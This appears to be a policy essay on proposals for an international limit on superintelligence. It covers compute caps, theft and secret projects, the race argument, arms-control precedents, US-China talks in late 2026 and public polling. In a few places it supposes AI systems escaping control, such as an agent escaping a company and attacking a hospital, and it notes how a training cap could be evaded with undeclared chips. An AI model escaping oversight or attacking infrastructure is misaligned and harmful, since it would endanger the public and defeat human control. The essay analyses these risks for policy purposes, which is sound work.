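
A limit on training does nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The draft caps further training of old models at 10^23 operations to keep people from greatly improving them. But 16 undeclared H100s could reach that cap in about ten weeks, so this would be one of the easiest rules to break. A ban on publishing new open-weight models might also be hard for China to accept, since Beijing is using open models to court other countries (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

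Theft gets around the limit in a similar way, because thieves who copy a finished model skip the training and need only enough chips to run it. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. For this reason, Christiano wants companies to improve their security before they improve their models. A treaty would help only if it came into force before anyone trained stronger models, so that there were none to steal. It would also create a risk, because inspectors from a rival country would see training code. The draft forbids them to take data or storage devices out of the building, but they could still remember what they had read.

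Secret government projects are probably the hardest to rule out. In 2025 MIRI's team thought large secret AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but governments might start to build them. Its draft agreement relies on satellites, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to detect them. Because no government would otherwise sign, the draft also allows gentler inspections of military and intelligence data centres, which are where a government would be most likely to cheat.

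A limit could still help despite these difficulties. A law that covered every project with more than 10,000 chips would apply to the companies that are closest to superintelligence today. But it would mainly delay superintelligence, and the delay would shrink each year that AI research continued.

### The race argument

The most common objection to a limit is that countries that obey it would lose to those that don't. Lord Markham, a Conservative peer, raised this in the House of Lords in January 2026, during a debate on an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). He said that whoever built superintelligence first would probably take everything, and that he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it than about the West doing so. Nuclear weapons require huge facilities that other countries can see, and North Korea built them anyway. He thought superintelligence would take fewer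 resources and be easier to hide.

For now he is wrong about the resources, because Al-Qaeda can't buy and power tens of thousands of advanced chips without anyone noticing. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate in the table, he could be right within a decade. An agreement would be less useful by then, which is a reason to reach one early.

The argument is stronger in China's case. MIRI's team, one of the strongest advocates of a halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

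Supporters of a moratorium reply that no country would gain from an AI system that nobody could control, even if it built the system first. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate, said that neither America, China nor Britain had an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or weapons.

This reply supports an agreement much better than it supports stopping alone. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. If its rival carries on, a government that stops still faces that 20% chance of disaster, and in the other 80% of cases its rival rules the world. If both stop, it faces neither risk. Lord Markham objected to a "one-sided moratorium", so he could accept one that bound everyone if he thought anybody could enforce it.

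How much a country would lose by slowing down also depends on its lead. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But he also thought China was "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If he is right about chips, America could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, though Chinese models have trailed American ones by much less than that.

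That week Washington also tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent abroad. This may protect the American lead, but it makes an agreement harder. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China. Export limits also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than one that depends on TSMC and ASML.

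### Companies that would slow down together

Thorbecke thinks the heads of AI companies blame China for a race that they drive mostly by competing with one another. Several have said they would slow down if others did too. Lord Hunt told peers that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in Davos that month that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

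A company head who promises to pause if everyone else does risks little, because they can be fairly sure that everyone else won't. The promise is still useful to a government, because someone who has publicly said that only competition prevents a pause can't easily oppose a law that binds all the competitors. Companies also need a way to know that the others have really stopped. They could let one another's auditors into their data centres without waiting for a treaty, though competition law might obstruct a private agreement to hold back products.

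### What arms control can teach

Advocates often cite nuclear treaties as proof that rivals can limit a dangerous technology even when they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the United States and the Soviet successor states inspected each other hundreds of times in the 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Many of the draft treaty's provisions, including its registers and short-notice inspections, come from agreements like these.

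Weapons inspectors have a great advantage over AI inspectors because they can use physical measurements to identify banned weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that came from the warheads. No instrument can distinguish a safe AI model from a dangerous one. An inspector can establish how much computation went into a model, but that is only a rough guide to what it can do and does not show what it would try to do.

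The paper also gives three reasons, drawn from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, why AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies are building AI. Weapons are physical objects that take large installations to make, whereas people can copy software. And AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The talks that led to the START treaty of 1991 took nine years, on and off. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall almost 20,000-fold over nine years.

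Nuclear treaties could also work despite some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb, yet the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. People who think superintelligence would escape control believe a single violation would be enough to make an AI treaty worthless. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

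The 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret programme. Like biological research, research on algorithms needs only small laboratories and knowledge that people carry in their heads. The draft's limits on research therefore resemble the biological convention, while its limits on large data centres are more like the better nuclear treaties. AI also differs from biological weapons in that many governments had decided germs were of little military use before giving them up, whereas they expect AI to make them richer and stronger.

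Peers who supported a moratorium preferred other precedents. Lord Hunt mentioned the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has ratified and which does have inspectors. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chose the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said that every country had signed it within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. The protocol still worked well, partly because companies could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to agree if Aguirre is right that weaker AI can provide most of the same benefits.

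AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because no country yet has a superintelligence to give up. MIRI's team cites the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers as a precedent for banning a weapon early, since governments agreed to it before armies depended on the lasers. But blinding lasers were a minor weapon that nobody expected to decide who would rule the world.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

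American and Chinese officials resumed official talks on AI safety in September 2026 after a two-year break. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". China calls it an AI dialogue, and neither announcement mentions a limit on superintelligence in the sense used in this debate.

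An incident channel is a modest but useful measure. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take the attack for an act of war. The channel would not stop the escape, but a quick call could prevent retaliation. Shortly before the visit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss.

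Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same interview, he said at one point that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and at another that it only required a human before a "major military operation". The difference is large because armies make thousands of small decisions about targets before a major operation. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The agreement also doesn't require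 the human to understand the decision, so an officer who approved whatever the system recommended would satisfy it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other initiatives cover more countries but are not binding. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A year is very little time to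 negotiate a treaty, but it may be enough for countries to agree on what to report to one another. MIRI's team also suggests starting with openness and confidence-building and adding limits later.

The British government avoided a direct answer when Lord Hunt asked what plans it had to propose an international moratorium. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that AI had to remain "secure and controllable" and restated the policy of regulating mainly how it is used. She pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and to Britain's work with other countries on measuring AI, but would not speculate about legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and using AI, which is a mild version of the race argument.

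Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, said that after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute he thought a moratorium "would be unenforceable", and he asked for consultation on regulating general-purpose AI instead. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. If the problem is enforcement, governments should pay for research into how to monitor chips, but if it is Trump, they can prepare an agreement and wait for his successor.

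### What the public would support

Polls show substantial public support for caution, but the results depend on the question. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question mentions a law, and someone can think AI is developing too fast because of electricity bills or jobs.

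In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published a poll of 2,000 American adults on a question closer to the proposed ban. In the poll, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That wording groups people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe and controllable. Respondents also weren't told what they might lose under a ban, or asked whether they would still want one if China refused to join.

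An agreement would need support outside America too. In 2026, Ipsos surveyed 32 countries and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Governments in the more enthusiastic countries may see a limit on AI as an attempt by richer countries to keep the benefits for themselves. They would probably want something in return for signing, and the draft treaty suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
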